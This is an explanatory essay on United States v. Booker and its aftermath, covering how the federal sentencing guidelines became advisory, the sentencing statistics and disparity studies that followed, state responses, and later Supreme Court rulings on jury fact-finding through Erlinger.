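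| Judge: another 566 grams | 36 | 324–405 |
| Judge: he obstructed justice | 38 | 360–life |

The judge sentenced Booker to 360 months, the lowest sentence in the final range and more than eight years above the top of the first range. The statute under which the jury convicted him allowed a sentence of ten years to life. Most courts had assumed after Apprendi that the statute alone set the maximum, which would have left Booker with no valid objection to the sentence, but under Blakely's definition his maximum was 262 months, the top of the first range.

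Stevens wrote for the same five justices who had formed the majorities in Apprendi and Blakely. He held that the rule from those cases also covered the federal guidelines, because by law a judge "shall impose" a sentence within the guideline range. Judges had some power to depart from the range, but he found that this made no difference, because in most cases the Commission had already considered every relevant factor and no departure was allowed. Booker's was a "run-of-the-mill drug case", and an appeals court would have reversed a judge who went above 262 months without the extra findings. Stevens also found it irrelevant that a commission had written the guidelines, since Booker faced the same additional years whoever wrote them.

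Breyer, dissenting on this point with Chief Justice William Rehnquist, O'Connor and Kennedy, argued that the founders must have expected judges to find some facts in choosing a sentence, because the first Congress had passed criminal statutes in 1790 with ranges of punishment. He also argued that legislators might be tempted to turn an element of a crime into a sentencing factor so that a judge could decide it, but the Commission could not do this because it had no power to define crimes. This is a good reason to worry less about deliberate evasion, but the Commission could still make a conviction matter less, as it had already done with the relevant-conduct rule.

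Stevens replied to the historical argument that sentencing had changed. Judges' findings now determined the sentencing range itself, and the resulting increases had become very large. In one case, enhancements raised a defendant's sentence from about 54 months to life, and in another from 57 months to 155 years. He wrote that the majority aimed to preserve the "substance" of the jury right under these new conditions. He also wrote that Watts, the acquitted-conduct case, had not decided what the right to a jury required, because the Court had considered only whether counting acquitted conduct punished someone twice for the same offence.

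Stevens conceded that the guidelines would not violate the Sixth Amendment if they merely recommended sentences, because a defendant has no right to have a jury find the facts that a judge weighs in exercising discretion.

### A second majority

The Court still had to decide what would happen to the guidelines. Breyer wrote the opinion on that question, for a different majority:

| Justices | Did the binding guidelines violate the jury right? | Should they become advisory? |
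|---|---|---|
| Stevens, Scalia, Souter, Thomas | Yes | No |
| Ginsburg | Yes | Yes |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor, Kennedy, Breyer | No | Yes |

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg was the only member of both majorities, and her vote was decisive in each. The other four justices who chose the remedy believed that nobody's rights had been violated. Ginsburg wrote no opinion explaining how she reconciled her two votes.

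Breyer's opinion struck out two provisions of the 1984 Act. One had required judges to sentence within the guideline range, and the other had set how strictly appeals courts enforced it. Judges would still have to calculate the range and consider it along with the statute's aims, such as deterrence and just punishment. But they could then choose any sentence the criminal statute allowed. Appeals courts would ask only whether the sentence was unreasonable.

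He presented this as a question about what Congress would have wanted if it had known in 1984 that binding guidelines that relied on facts found by judges were unconstitutional. The Act spoke of what "the court" should consider at sentencing, and he read this to mean a judge without a jury. More importantly, he thought juries would undermine the consistency that Congress wanted. He imagined two men who commit extortion. One threatens a colleague for a few dollars, while the other demands far more and has dead animals delivered to his victim's home. If the prosecutor charges only the basic crime, a judge bound by the jury's findings would have to sentence them alike.

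Breyer applied the same argument to Booker. A prosecutor could fix Booker's sentencing range by charging him with 658.5 grams of crack, or 92.5, or less. Another prosecutor might charge an identical dealer differently. Juries would also have to apply definitions that the Commission had written for judges, such as "relevant conduct", and estimate losses in securities frauds. Judges could still use their own findings to lower a sentence but not to raise one, which Breyer thought Congress would never have accepted.

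### The remedy that Stevens wanted

Stevens, now dissenting, would have kept the guidelines binding but changed who found the facts. To get a sentence above the range that the verdict supported, prosecutors would have had to prove the necessary facts to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt or get the defendant to admit them. Judges would otherwise have sentenced as before. With one more jury finding, Booker could lawfully have received the same 360-month sentence. If a jury had found the additional 566 grams, his range would have been 324 to 405 months, and the judge could have considered the obstruction himself when choosing a sentence within it.

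Many cases would not have needed even that. The ranges overlapped, so a judge could sometimes find a fact and stay below the ceiling set by the jury's verdict. Stevens gave the example of an offender whose range of 130 to 162 months rises to 151 to 188 because he had a gun. The judge could make the gun finding without a jury and impose anything from 151 to 162 months. The government had also conceded that 45% of federal sentences involved no enhancements. Prosecutors were already putting facts such as leadership of a criminal group into indictments and asking defendants who pleaded guilty to waive their rights under Blakely.

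The dissenters had better evidence of what Congress wanted. The Senate had passed its bill for binding guidelines by 85 votes to 3, and in 2003 Congress had tightened the limits on departures from them. Scalia observed that no newspaper would have reported the 1984 Act under the headline "Congress reaffirms judge-based sentencing". He found it "wonderfully ironic" that the majority had rescued a law against discretionary sentencing by removing the parts that prevented it. Breyer answered that the system Congress had chosen, with binding rules and judges as fact-finders, was no longer available, so the Court had to drop one feature or the other. That is true, but it does not explain why Congress would have preferred to keep judges as fact-finders rather than keep the rules binding.

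His argument about prosecutors is stronger, because a jury can decide only the facts that prosecutors choose to charge. Stevens replied that prosecutors still had this power under the existing guidelines, since lawyers were already bargaining over which facts to put before the judge. And a prosecutor who needs to prove facts only by a preponderance of the evidence can make a more convincing threat than one who must prove them beyond a reasonable doubt. Fraud cases would have been difficult, as he acknowledged, but most of the affected cases involved drug quantities, guns and other facts that juries could readily decide.

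Scalia was also sceptical about review for unreasonableness. He argued that if appeals courts reversed judges merely for rejecting the guidelines, the guidelines would again be binding, and so unconstitutional. If the courts approved whatever a judge did after reciting the right words, sentences would vary as they had before 1984. He predicted a "discordant symphony" of standards. Breyer said that appeals would help to reduce differences in sentencing, though he did not promise the uniformity of the old system. He added that the Commission would keep revising its guidelines and that Congress was free to design something better.

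### Did the remedy serve the right?

The remedy cures the constitutional violation. The right Stevens described applies to facts that raise the legal maximum sentence, and a defendant has no constitutional right to binding guidelines. Once the guidelines stopped setting maximums, the only one left was in the criminal statute, and for Booker that was life imprisonment. His conviction for 50 grams was now enough to support a thirty-year sentence. Scalia's own burglary example leads to this result, since it allows a legislature to make every burglar eligible for forty years and let a judge decide who deserves that sentence.

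Making the guidelines advisory did very little to achieve the aim Stevens had set, which was to keep the jury between the individual and the government. The judge resentencing Booker could again find the additional 566 grams by a preponderance of the evidence, without a jury, then calculate the same range of 360 months to life and impose the same sentence. The judge could now also choose a shorter sentence, which might spare a defendant years in prison if the judge thought the guidelines too harsh. But Booker had complained that a judge had decided a question that belonged to a jury, and giving judges more discretion did not address that complaint. Stevens wrote that the Court had "effectively eliminated" the right that Apprendi was meant to protect.

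His own remedy would have produced few additional jury findings either. In 2002, 97.1% of federal sentences under the guidelines followed plea agreements, and almost half of the cases that went to trial involved no enhancements. On those figures, juries would have decided enhancements for fewer than two defendants in a hundred. The others would have gained mainly in plea bargaining, and only if the prosecutor's evidence was weak enough for the higher standard of proof to matter. Still, his remedy would have given defendants a right to have a jury decide enhancements, which the advisory system did not.

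Fanfan's case shows the difference most clearly. His trial judge sentenced him on the jury's verdict alone, and the Supreme Court agreed that this did not violate the Sixth Amendment. But it vacated the sentence and let the government seek a new one under the advisory guidelines, where the judge could count the extra cocaine and the crack.

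## What the rulings changed in sentencing after 2005

Booker let judges sentence outside the guideline range but set no clear limit on how far outside, and appeals courts disagreed about which sentences were "unreasonable". The Supreme Court settled most of the disagreement in three 2007 decisions, which still govern federal sentencing.

### How much freedom judges have

Victor Rita lied to a grand jury investigating sales of machine-gun parts. His guideline range was 33 to 41 months. He asked for less because of his poor health and long military service, but the judge gave him 33 months. In *Rita v. United States*, the Court held that an appeals court may presume a sentence within the range to be reasonable, because the Commission and the trial judge have then separately reached the same answer. A trial judge may not presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable and must decide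 independently what the offender deserves.

Justice Scalia agreed with the result but argued that the problem in Booker could return. If an appeals court would strike down a robber's twenty-year sentence as unreasonable unless he had shot someone, and only the judge had found that he did, the judge's finding would again be what made the sentence lawful. The majority answered that a non-binding presumption does not stop a judge from imposing a longer sentence based on the jury's findings alone. That is true of the presumption, but Scalia was objecting to any appellate review of a sentence's length.

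In *Gall v. United States*, the Court made that review much weaker. As a university student, Brian Gall joined a group selling ecstasy, earned about $30,000 and quit after seven months. By the time prosecutors charged him, he had graduated and was working in construction. His range was 30 to 37 months in prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation. The appeals court reversed because it thought such a large reduction needed extraordinary circumstances. The Supreme Court restored the sentence. It held that appeals courts must defer to the trial judge whether the sentence is inside or outside the range, although a judge who moves further from the range needs a stronger justification.

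*Kimbrough v. United States*, decided the same day, concerned the guidelines' rule that treated one gram of crack as equal to 100 grams of powder cocaine. Derrick Kimbrough had pleaded guilty to dealing in both drugs and to a gun charge, and his guideline range was 228 to 270 months. If all the cocaine had been powder, the range would have been 97 to 106 months. The judge thought the ratio unjust and imposed 180 months, the shortest sentence the statutes allowed. The Court upheld the sentence, so judges may now reject a guideline simply because they disagree with its policy.

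Federal judges now sentence in two steps. They first calculate the guidelines range, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026) describes as the "starting point and anchor" for every sentence. They then choose a sentence in light of that range and the aims Congress listed. Until November 2025, there was a step between these two, when judges considered the guidelines' own grounds for departing from the range. Judges acting on their own had largely stopped using those grounds by the time the Sentencing Commission abolished them.

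The calculation still works much as it did in the 1990s. For the cocaine seller in the earlier example, a judge today would make the same three findings by the same low standard of proof, although the drug tables are now somewhat lower. But even a judge who believed the informant could now impose six years if the judge thought that was enough.

### How often judges stay within the range

By the U.S. Sentencing Commission's counts, roughly seven in ten federal sentences fell within the guideline range in the year before Blakely. The Commission's *Continuing Impact of United States v. Booker on Federal Sentencing* (2012) gives shares of 63.3% for drug trafficking and 79.7% for firearms offences between May 2003 and June 2004, just after Congress made it harder for judges to sentence outside the range. After Gall, from December 2007 to September 2011, the share for all crimes was 53.9%.

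The share of sentences within the guideline range fell to 41.9% in 2022 and then recovered to 51.5% in fiscal year 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*. The Commission's *Quarterly Data Report* (2026) puts the share at 59.1% for October 2025 to March 2026. Much of this latest increase comes from a change in how the Commission calculates the range, rather than a return towards the old system. Some districts offer shorter sentences to defendants who plead guilty quickly, mostly in immigration cases. The Commission used to count those sentences as below the range. It now subtracts the discount when calculating the range, so many of them count as within it, and they make up 5 of the 59 percentage points.

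The mix of cases affects the share of sentences within the guideline range even more. Immigration crimes made up about 38% of federal sentences in 2025, and judges sentenced 69.8% of those offenders within the range. For all other crimes together, the share works out to about 40% in 2025 and about 43% in the first half of fiscal year 2026. In drug trafficking cases, it was 29% in 2025.

Most sentences below the guideline range have the prosecutor's support. In 2025, prosecutors asked for or agreed to a lower sentence in about 25% of all cases, often because the defendant had helped them catch someone else or had pleaded guilty early. Judges went below the range without the prosecutor's support in 18.6% of cases. The shares were similar from 2007 to 2011, at 26.8% with the prosecutor's support and 17.4% without it.

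Sentences above the guideline range rose from about 2% of all sentences between 2007 and 2011 to almost 5% in 2025. Only 3,139 people received one in 2025, but their cases most closely resemble Blakely's, and a federal judge now needs no jury finding to go above the range. In the first half of fiscal year 2026, the median increase above the range was nine months.

Counting sentences within the range also understates how much the guidelines still matter, because a judge may start from the range and subtract a few months. The Sentencing Commission therefore compared the average sentence with the average bottom of the range. The average sentence was 10.2% lower in fiscal year 2004 and 17.9% lower in 2011. The two averages mostly rose and fell together, except for fraud and child pornography, for which Congress and the Commission had raised the ranges sharply. For child pornography offences other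 than production, the average bottom of the range rose from 36 months before 2003 to 115 months after Gall. The average sentence also rose, but by less, from 34 months to 93.

### Sentence length

Giving judges more discretion did not produce a general fall in prison terms. The 2012 report gives these averages, in months:

| Period | All crimes | Drug trafficking | Firearms | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
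| June 1996 to April 2003 | 49 | 72 | 56 | 13 |
| May 2003 to June 2004 | 53 | 81 | 57 | 16 |
| January 2005 to December 2007 | 54 | 83 | 58 | 19 |
| December 2007 to September 2011 | 49 | 75 | 59 | 25 |

Much of the fall in average sentences after 2007 had other causes. Immigration cases, which bring short sentences, grew from 18.9% of the caseload in 2003–04 to 29% after *Gall*, and the Commission and Congress both reduced the penalties for crack. In fiscal year 2025, the average sentence was 47 months and the median was 18, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials in Each Circuit and District* and its companion tables. Without immigration cases, the average would have been about 69 months. Drug traffickers received 87 months on average, more than in any period in the table, but the comparison is approximate because the Commission changed how it classifies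 crimes in 2018.

### Differences between judges

The Sentencing Commission found in 2012 that sentences depended more than before on which judge a defendant got. It measured how often each judge sentenced below the guideline range without the prosecutor's support. In two-thirds of federal districts, judges' rates differed least in 2003–04 and most after Gall. In some districts, the rates of judges with similar caseloads differed by 30 percentage points or more. But a district can have several courthouses that handle different kinds of crime, and the Commission did not compare judges within the same courthouse.

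Ryan Scott's *Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity After Booker* (2010) avoids that weakness. Scott studied ten judges at the federal courthouse in Boston, which assigns cases to judges at random. Each judge should therefore see similar offenders over enough cases, so a lasting gap between their average sentences probably comes from the judges themselves. Scott found that the judge's effect on sentence length had roughly doubled. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the gap between the most lenient and the harshest judges grew to more than two years. Some judges went below the range far more often than before Booker, while others hardly changed.

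Crystal Yang's *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014) also found that differences between judges had doubled. It used the same approach on almost 400,000 defendants across the country, so its result does not depend on ten judges in one city. Being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than the court's average added about three months to a sentence before Booker and about six after Gall and Kimbrough. Judges appointed after Booker, who had never worked under binding guidelines, followed them less closely than judges appointed earlier.

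This is the best-supported criticism of the advisory system. Appeals have done little to "iron out" differences between judges, though Breyer had expected them to. Defendants and prosecutors appeal few sentences, and since Gall an appeals court has to accept both lenient and severe sentences for similar crimes, provided each is reasonable. Still, six months is much less than the seventeen-year spread in the extortion case that judges considered in 1974. Part of the six-month difference also comes from prosecutors. Yang found signs that they decided whether to bring charges with mandatory minimums partly based on which judge had the case.

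### Why studies of racial disparity disagree

The 2012 report also estimated that black men were receiving sentences 19.5% longer than those of similar white men after Gall, compared with 5.5% longer in 2003–04. The Commission used multivariate regression to compare offenders who were alike on recorded factors, including the type of crime, the bottom of the guideline range and any mandatory minimum. It warned against reading the gap as bias by judges, because its data left out things a judge can properly consider, such as an offender's past violence or steady job.

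Joshua Fischman and Max Schanzenbach reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Racial Disparities Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2012). They studied the effects of rule changes that gave judges more discretion in 1996, less in 2003, and more again in 2005 and 2007. If judges' discretion causes racial disparity, the disparity should grow when judges gain discretion and shrink when they lose it. They found that it mostly stayed the same or shrank when judges had more discretion. They attributed the increase in disparity after 2005 mainly to mandatory minimums, which judges cannot go below just because they disagree with the guidelines.

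Most earlier studies compared offenders who had the same guideline range. *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (2013), by Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi, questioned this method because the range itself depends on what the prosecutor charged, what the lawyers agreed in a plea bargain and what the judge found. If a prosecutor charges a black defendant more heavily than a white one arrested for the same conduct, the two will have different ranges, and the study will treat them as different cases. Starr and Rehavi instead followed people from arrest to sentence. They then looked for a sudden change in the racial gap when the Court decided Booker, to separate the ruling's effect from existing trends. They found an unexplained gap, much of it traceable to mandatory minimum charges, but no sign that Booker had widened it.

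Yang's *Free at Last?* (2015) used data on all federal defendants and found that the gap in sentence length between black and white defendants had grown by almost two months after Booker, about 4% of the average sentence. Disparities were larger among judges appointed after the ruling. Prosecutors were also charging black defendants with offenses that carried longer mandatory minimums.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies measured different things. The Commission measured the racial gap at the last stage of a case, while Starr and Rehavi measured what had accumulated since arrest. The Commission's 5.5% also comes from the period when differences were smallest, which makes later growth look large by comparison. A search for a sudden jump in January 2005, on the other hand, would miss the gradual change that Yang reports, which came as new judges replaced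 old ones. Booker may have widened the gap a little over the years, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that differences between judges have grown. The studies of charging all found that prosecutors' use of mandatory minimums contributes to the racial gap, and moving facts from one judge's discretion to another's will not change that.

### Almost nobody has a trial

In fiscal year 2025, 97.7% of the people sentenced in federal court had pleaded guilty. The Sentencing Commission counted 1,563 convictions at trial among 66,662 cases, and a few of those trials had no jury. The plea rate was already 97.1% in 2002, before Blakely and Booker, so the rulings did not revive trials. Only 0.3% of defendants in immigration cases went to trial, which lowers the overall trial rate, but the rate was still only 3.6% without those cases. People charged with the most serious crimes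 are the most likely to want a jury. A quarter of murder convictions came after a trial, compared with 2.1% of drug trafficking convictions. In the first half of fiscal year 2026, trials again made up 2.3% of the cases for which the Commission had the new sentencing forms.

*Shadows Cast by Jury Trial Rights on Federal Plea Bargaining Outcomes* (2020) concludes that the average federal defendant does not get a better plea offer because of jury trial rights. Under the usual theory, as the article describes it, these rights should help even defendants who plead guilty, because both sides bargain over what they expect to happen at trial. Anything that makes a conviction harder gives the prosecutor more reason to avoid a trial, and so should improve the offer.

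Bibas (2001), in *Judicial Fact-Finding and Sentence Enhancements in a World of Guilty Pleas*, explained how a jury right could even leave defendants worse off. His argument, which Breyer used in Blakely, is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the guidelines are binding, and a woman with no record admits selling 400 grams of cocaine but denies selling another two kilograms. Pleading guilty normally takes three levels off. With the drug tables of 2001, her range in months would be:

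| | She wins on the two kilograms | She loses on the two kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| Pleads guilty, and a judge decides the amount | 37–46 | 57–71 |
| Goes to trial, and a jury decides the amount | 51–63 | 78–97 |

If judges decide amounts, she can plead guilty, keep the discount and still dispute the two kilograms at a hearing. If juries decide them and the prosecutor refuses a partial plea, she must either admit everything and face 57 to 71 months or go to trial on everything. Compared with pleading guilty, and using the bottom of each range, winning at trial would shorten her sentence by six months and losing would lengthen it by 21. She would need almost a four-in-five chance of winning on the amount to make the trial worthwhile. Many people innocent of the larger sale would sensibly admit to it.

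King and Klein (2001), in *Apprendi and Plea Bargaining*, challenged Bibas's account. The hearing he wanted to protect already carried a risk for defendants, who could lose the discount for accepting responsibility if they falsely denied relevant conduct. Prosecutors had also always used such discounts to obtain pleas. In *Apprendi and the Dynamics of Guilty Pleas* (2001), Bibas replied that Apprendi had changed the bargaining, because a prosecutor could now use these discounts to make a defendant concede the enhancement as well as the crime.

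The argument is sound for defendants in the woman's position, but it assumes that the prosecutor can prove the two kilograms to a jury and that the defendant must dispute everything or nothing. If the only evidence is an informant's word, the woman may well have the four-in-five chance she needs. Lawmakers can also let a defendant plead guilty to the crime and have a jury decide only the enhancement, which would let her keep her discount and get the higher standard of proof.

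Because of Booker's remedy, sentencing under the federal guidelines never really tested Bibas's prediction. A federal defendant can still plead guilty and dispute an enhancement before a judge, as Bibas wanted. The drawback he described remains for facts that raise a statutory maximum sentence, and in states where juries decide aggravating facts.

### What the states chose

Kansas, which Scalia cited as an example in *Blakely*, had changed its law after the state supreme court's ruling in *State v. Gould* (2001). Under the new law, a unanimous jury must find any fact used to exceed the sentencing range, and the trial judge decides whether the jury hears the evidence for it during the trial or in a separate hearing afterwards.

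Washington, where Blakely arose, passed a similar law in 2005. Prosecutors must give notice of the aggravating facts before the trial or plea, and the jury normally hears the evidence for them during the trial, though some allegations get a separate hearing. Minnesota also created sentencing juries in 2005, but its legislators widened the guideline ranges the same year, so that a judge could go 20% above the recommended sentence with no additional finding. This let judges lawfully impose some sentences that would otherwise have required a jury finding.

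North Carolina's 2005 law addresses the problem Bibas identified. A defendant can plead guilty to the crime but deny the aggravating factor, and the court must then call a jury to decide that factor alone. In all four states, the jury only finds the facts, and the judge still decides whether they justify a longer sentence and how much longer.

These laws show that O'Connor was too pessimistic in Blakely when she feared that states would have to abandon guidelines. They also show that states could avoid Breyer's "17-element robbery crime", since a jury can decide the aggravating facts at a short second hearing. There is no national count of how often these juries sit, and state commissions generally publish the number of sentences above the range, which includes cases where the defendant admitted the aggravating fact. Upward departures became rarer in Minnesota after Blakely. Prosecutors may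 have dropped allegations they could not prove to a jury, which would be the bargaining benefit Scalia predicted, but the wider ranges also reduced their need to seek departures.

Ohio and Tennessee did what O'Connor had warned about. Ohio law had required judges to make certain findings before imposing more than the minimum sentence, or the maximum, for a crime. In *State v. Foster* (2006), the Ohio Supreme Court held that this violated the right to a jury, and removed the requirement. Offenders who had never been to prison lost a legal presumption in favour of the shortest term, and juries did not take over the fact-finding. Tennessee's legislators reached much the same result in 2005 by making the factors that had controlled sentences advisory. The state's supreme court had at first held that the old law survived *Blakely*, and did not reverse itself until 2007.

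California tried both approaches. For most serious crimes, its law set three possible terms, and a judge had to choose the middle one unless aggravating or mitigating facts justified another. John Cunningham was convicted of continuous sexual abuse of a child, which carried a term of 6, 12 or 16 years. The judge found six aggravating facts, including the child's vulnerability, and imposed 16 years. California's supreme court had approved the system because, in its view, the law only guided judges' traditional discretion. In *Cunningham v. California* (2007), the US Supreme Court disagreed, 6–3. It held that the jury's verdict allowed at most 12 years, so a jury had to find the facts that justified 16.

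The Court pointed out that California could either give those facts to juries or let judges choose freely among the three terms. Legislators chose the second option within about two months. A judge could then impose sixteen years on the verdict alone, and had to state reasons but did not have to find any facts. The change was supposed to be temporary, but legislators kept renewing it for more than a decade.

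Since January 2022, California has again barred judges from exceeding the middle term unless the defendant admits aggravating facts or a jury finds them beyond a reasonable doubt. If the defendant has waived a jury, a judge can make those findings by the same standard. Certified records can still prove earlier convictions. A defendant can also ask for a separate hearing on most of the aggravating facts, so that jurors do not hear about them while deciding guilt. No court forced the state to make this change, because letting judges choose freely among the three terms had satisfied the Sixth Amendment. Legislators gave juries this role because they wanted to limit the longest sentences.

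## Later criminal rulings on jury findings, 2009 to 2026

The *Apprendi* rule began with facts that raise the maximum prison term for a single crime. But a judge may also order several terms to run one after another, impose a fine, or send someone back to prison for breaking the conditions of release, and each decision can depend on facts that no jury has considered. Between 2009 and 2024, the Supreme Court decided six cases that tested how far the rule extended:

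| Case | Disputed fact | Without that fact | With it | Who must find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Oregon v. Ice* (2009) | The crimes were separate incidents or did separate harm | 90 months in total | 340 months in total | Judge |
| *Southern Union v. United States* (2012) | How many days the crime lasted | Fine of up to $50,000 | Fine of up to $38.1 million | Jury |
| *Alleyne v. United States* (2013) | A robber brandished a gun | At least 5 years | At least 7 years | Jury |
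| *Hurst v. Florida* (2016) | The murder had an aggravating feature | Life in prison | Death | Jury |
| *United States v. Haymond* (2019) | A released prisoner committed a new crime | Up to 2 years | 5 years to life | Jury |
| *Erlinger v. United States* (2024) | Earlier burglaries happened on separate occasions | Up to 10 years | 15 years to life | Jury |

### Consecutive terms and fines

Thomas Ice managed an apartment complex in Oregon, where he twice entered an apartment and sexually assaulted an eleven-year-old girl. A jury convicted him of six crimes. Under Oregon law, his prison terms would run at the same time unless the judge found, for example, that the crimes were separate incidents or caused different kinds of harm. The judge made such findings and ordered several of the terms to run consecutively, which added almost 21 years.

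The Supreme Court upheld the sentence by five votes to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that judges alone had decided in England and early America whether an offender served multiple prison terms at the same time or one after another, so Oregon had taken nothing away from juries. The state could also have made consecutive terms automatic or left the choice entirely to judges, and she saw little sense in forbidding Oregon's milder rule. She added that if juries had to find the facts behind consecutive terms, they might next have to find those behind fines, restitution and the length of supervision after prison.

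Justice Antonin Scalia replied in dissent that Oregon law entitled Ice to concurrent terms unless someone found further facts, and that the majority was reviving arguments the Court had rejected in *Apprendi* and *Blakely*. He was right about the logic of those cases, because Washington State could also have given judges full discretion over kidnappers' sentences, and the Court had not accepted that as a reason to let a judge decide whether Blakely had acted with deliberate cruelty.

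Three years later, the same historical argument helped the defendant, a gas company called Southern Union. The company had kept liquid mercury without a permit in a building in Pawtucket, Rhode Island. Youths broke in, played with the mercury and spread it around their apartment complex. The law allowed a fine of up to $50,000 for each day of the violation. Prosecutors alleged 762 days, but the jurors could convict the company without agreeing on more than one. The trial judge imposed a $6 million fine and ordered the company to spend another $12 million on community service.

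The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that fines were the most common punishment for lesser crimes in colonial America, and that early juries had often found the facts that determined the amount, such as the value of stolen goods. She dismissed Ginsburg's remark about fines in *Ice* as an aside that did not bind the Court. Justice Stephen Breyer disagreed, arguing that judges at the founding had usually chosen the size of a fine themselves. He also worried about asking jurors to calculate the gains and losses from a complicated corporate crime.

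### Minimum sentences and the death penalty

Allen Alleyne and an accomplice faked car trouble to stop a shop manager who was driving the day's takings to the bank. The accomplice approached the manager with a gun. Using or carrying a gun in such a robbery brought at least five years in prison, and brandishing it brought at least seven. The jury marked on its form that Alleyne had used or carried a gun, but left the box for brandishing blank. The judge found that the accomplice had brandished it and sentenced Alleyne to seven years on that charge.

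The Court had approved this procedure in *Harris* in 2002, but overruled that case in *Alleyne* by five votes to four. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a crime's legal sentencing range includes a minimum as well as a maximum, and that raising the minimum makes the punishment harsher because the judge can no longer choose a lower sentence. Breyer again cast the deciding vote, this time for the defendant. He still disagreed with *Apprendi*, but thought it made no sense to require juries to find facts that permit a longer sentence but not facts that compel one.

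*Alleyne* also ended the rule from *McMillan*, the Pennsylvania case about visible guns. Prosecutors would now have to prove to a jury that Dennison, the 73-year-old in that case, visibly possessed his gun. They could easily do so, and his judge would still have to give him five years, because *Alleyne* left mandatory minimums in place. The ruling helps defendants when the fact is in real doubt, as it may be with the drug quantities that trigger federal mandatory minimums.

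*Hurst* concerned a jury with only an advisory role. Timothy Hurst murdered a co-worker at a Florida restaurant. The jury recommended death by seven votes to five, without saying which aggravating facts it had found. State law required the judge to make her own findings before imposing a death sentence. Florida argued that the jury's recommendation necessarily included the required finding. The Court rejected this argument, eight to one, because the judge was free to disregard the jury's views.

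Even in death-penalty cases, the right to a jury covers the facts but not the choice of punishment. In *McKinney v. Arizona* (2020), the Court held that a jury need not weigh the aggravating facts against the mitigating ones. Since 2023, Florida has let juries recommend death by a vote of eight to four if all twelve jurors agree on at least one aggravating fact.

### Release after prison, and earlier crimes

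Most federal prisoners serve a period of supervised release after prison. A probation officer monitors them, and a judge who finds by a preponderance of the evidence that they broke the conditions can send them back. Andre Haymond was on supervised release after serving 38 months for possessing child pornography when officers searched his phone and computers and found 59 more images. The judge found it more likely than not that he had knowingly possessed 13 of them.

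For most violations, the judge could have returned Haymond to prison for up to two years. For certain sex crimes, a special provision required at least five years and allowed life. The judge imposed five years and said he would probably have chosen two or less if the law had let him.

Five justices agreed that this was unconstitutional, but for different reasons. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for four of them, applied *Alleyne* because a judge's finding had triggered a mandatory minimum. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that this reasoning threatened every revocation of supervised release. He saw a return to prison as part of the original sentence, a sanction for breaking the court's trust. Breyer largely shared Alito's view of ordinary revocations, but he thought this provision was too much like punishment for a new crime because it applied only to listed offences and required the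 judge to impose a long minimum term. The majority needed Breyer's vote, so ordinary revocations still don't require a jury.

*Erlinger* limited the exception for earlier convictions. Paul Erlinger pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a convicted felon. The federal Armed Career Criminal Act would raise his sentence if he had three earlier convictions for violent or serious drug crimes committed on different occasions. In 1991, he had burgled a pizza shop, a sporting goods shop and two restaurants within days of each other. Prosecutors counted these as separate occasions, while he called them one episode. The answer depended on when and where the burglaries happened and how they were connected. A judge decided that they were separate and sentenced him to 15 years.

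The Court held, by six votes to three, that a unanimous jury must decide. Gorsuch wrote that a judge may find only that an earlier conviction exists and which elements the crime had, not what the offender did. Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that judges had traditionally handled questions about criminal records and, as Breyer had argued in *Almendarez-Torres*, that jurors who heard about old burglaries might convict for the wrong reason. Gorsuch answered that jurors can decide guilt first and hear about the record afterwards, a procedure several states had adopted after *Blakely*.

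### Where the line falls

Five of the six rulings fit a single test. A jury must find any fact that determines the minimum or maximum sentence set by a legislature, but a judge can find facts that only help in choosing a sentence between the two. Thomas drew this distinction in *Alleyne*, and it explains why *Booker*'s advisory guidelines survived all the later cases.

*Ice* does not fit the rule, because the judge's findings lifted a legal limit on the total sentence. The majority reasoned that the rule protects only the jury's traditional role, which never included decisions about consecutive terms. This at least distinguishes *Ice* from *Southern Union*. But history is an uncertain guide when the records are thin and justices read them differently, as Sotomayor and Breyer did over fines. The exception for earlier convictions has even weaker historical support. Gorsuch plainly doubted it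 in *Erlinger*, but kept it because nobody in the case had asked the Court to overrule it.

The rulings are therefore best described as a fairly clear rule with two exceptions, neither of which follows from the rule's reasoning. The rule also still has the weakness O'Connor found in *Apprendi*, since it gives juries nothing more to decide where the law sets one wide sentencing range.

### Conduct that the jury rejected

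That limit on the rule matters most after a partial acquittal. In *Watts*, the Court had let judges lengthen a sentence for acquitted conduct, and federal appeals courts continued to allow this after *Booker* because an advisory range sets no legal maximum. Of the more than 62,000 people sentenced in fiscal year 2022, the Sentencing Commission counted just 286 whom a jury or judge had acquitted of at least one charge or convicted only of a lesser one.

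For those few, the effect can be large. In one case, jurors in Washington, D.C., convicted Joseph Jones, Desmond Thurston and Antwuan Ball of selling small amounts of crack but acquitted them of a wider drug conspiracy. The judge found that the conspiracy had existed and counted it at sentencing. Criminal Legal News' *Acquitted Conduct Sentencing* gives their sentences as 180, 194 and 225 months. A juror who had spent months on the trial wrote to the judge to complain that the verdicts were not being given proper weight. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2014, Scalia, Thomas and Ginsburg dissented. Scalia thought the sentences might be unlawfully long without the judge's conspiracy finding, in which case the finding functioned as an element of the crime.

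Defenders of the practice first cite the point in *Watts* that an acquittal shows only a reasonable doubt. Verdicts can also be hard to interpret. Jurors who acquit someone of using a gun in a drug deal may believe that he had the gun but doubt its connection to the deal. And a rule that excluded only acquitted conduct would be odd, because judges could still count accusations that prosecutors never put before a jury. Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, accepted this last point in 2015. He called reliance on either kind of conduct "a dubious infringement" of the right to a jury, but thought that ending it would require a large revision of sentencing law.

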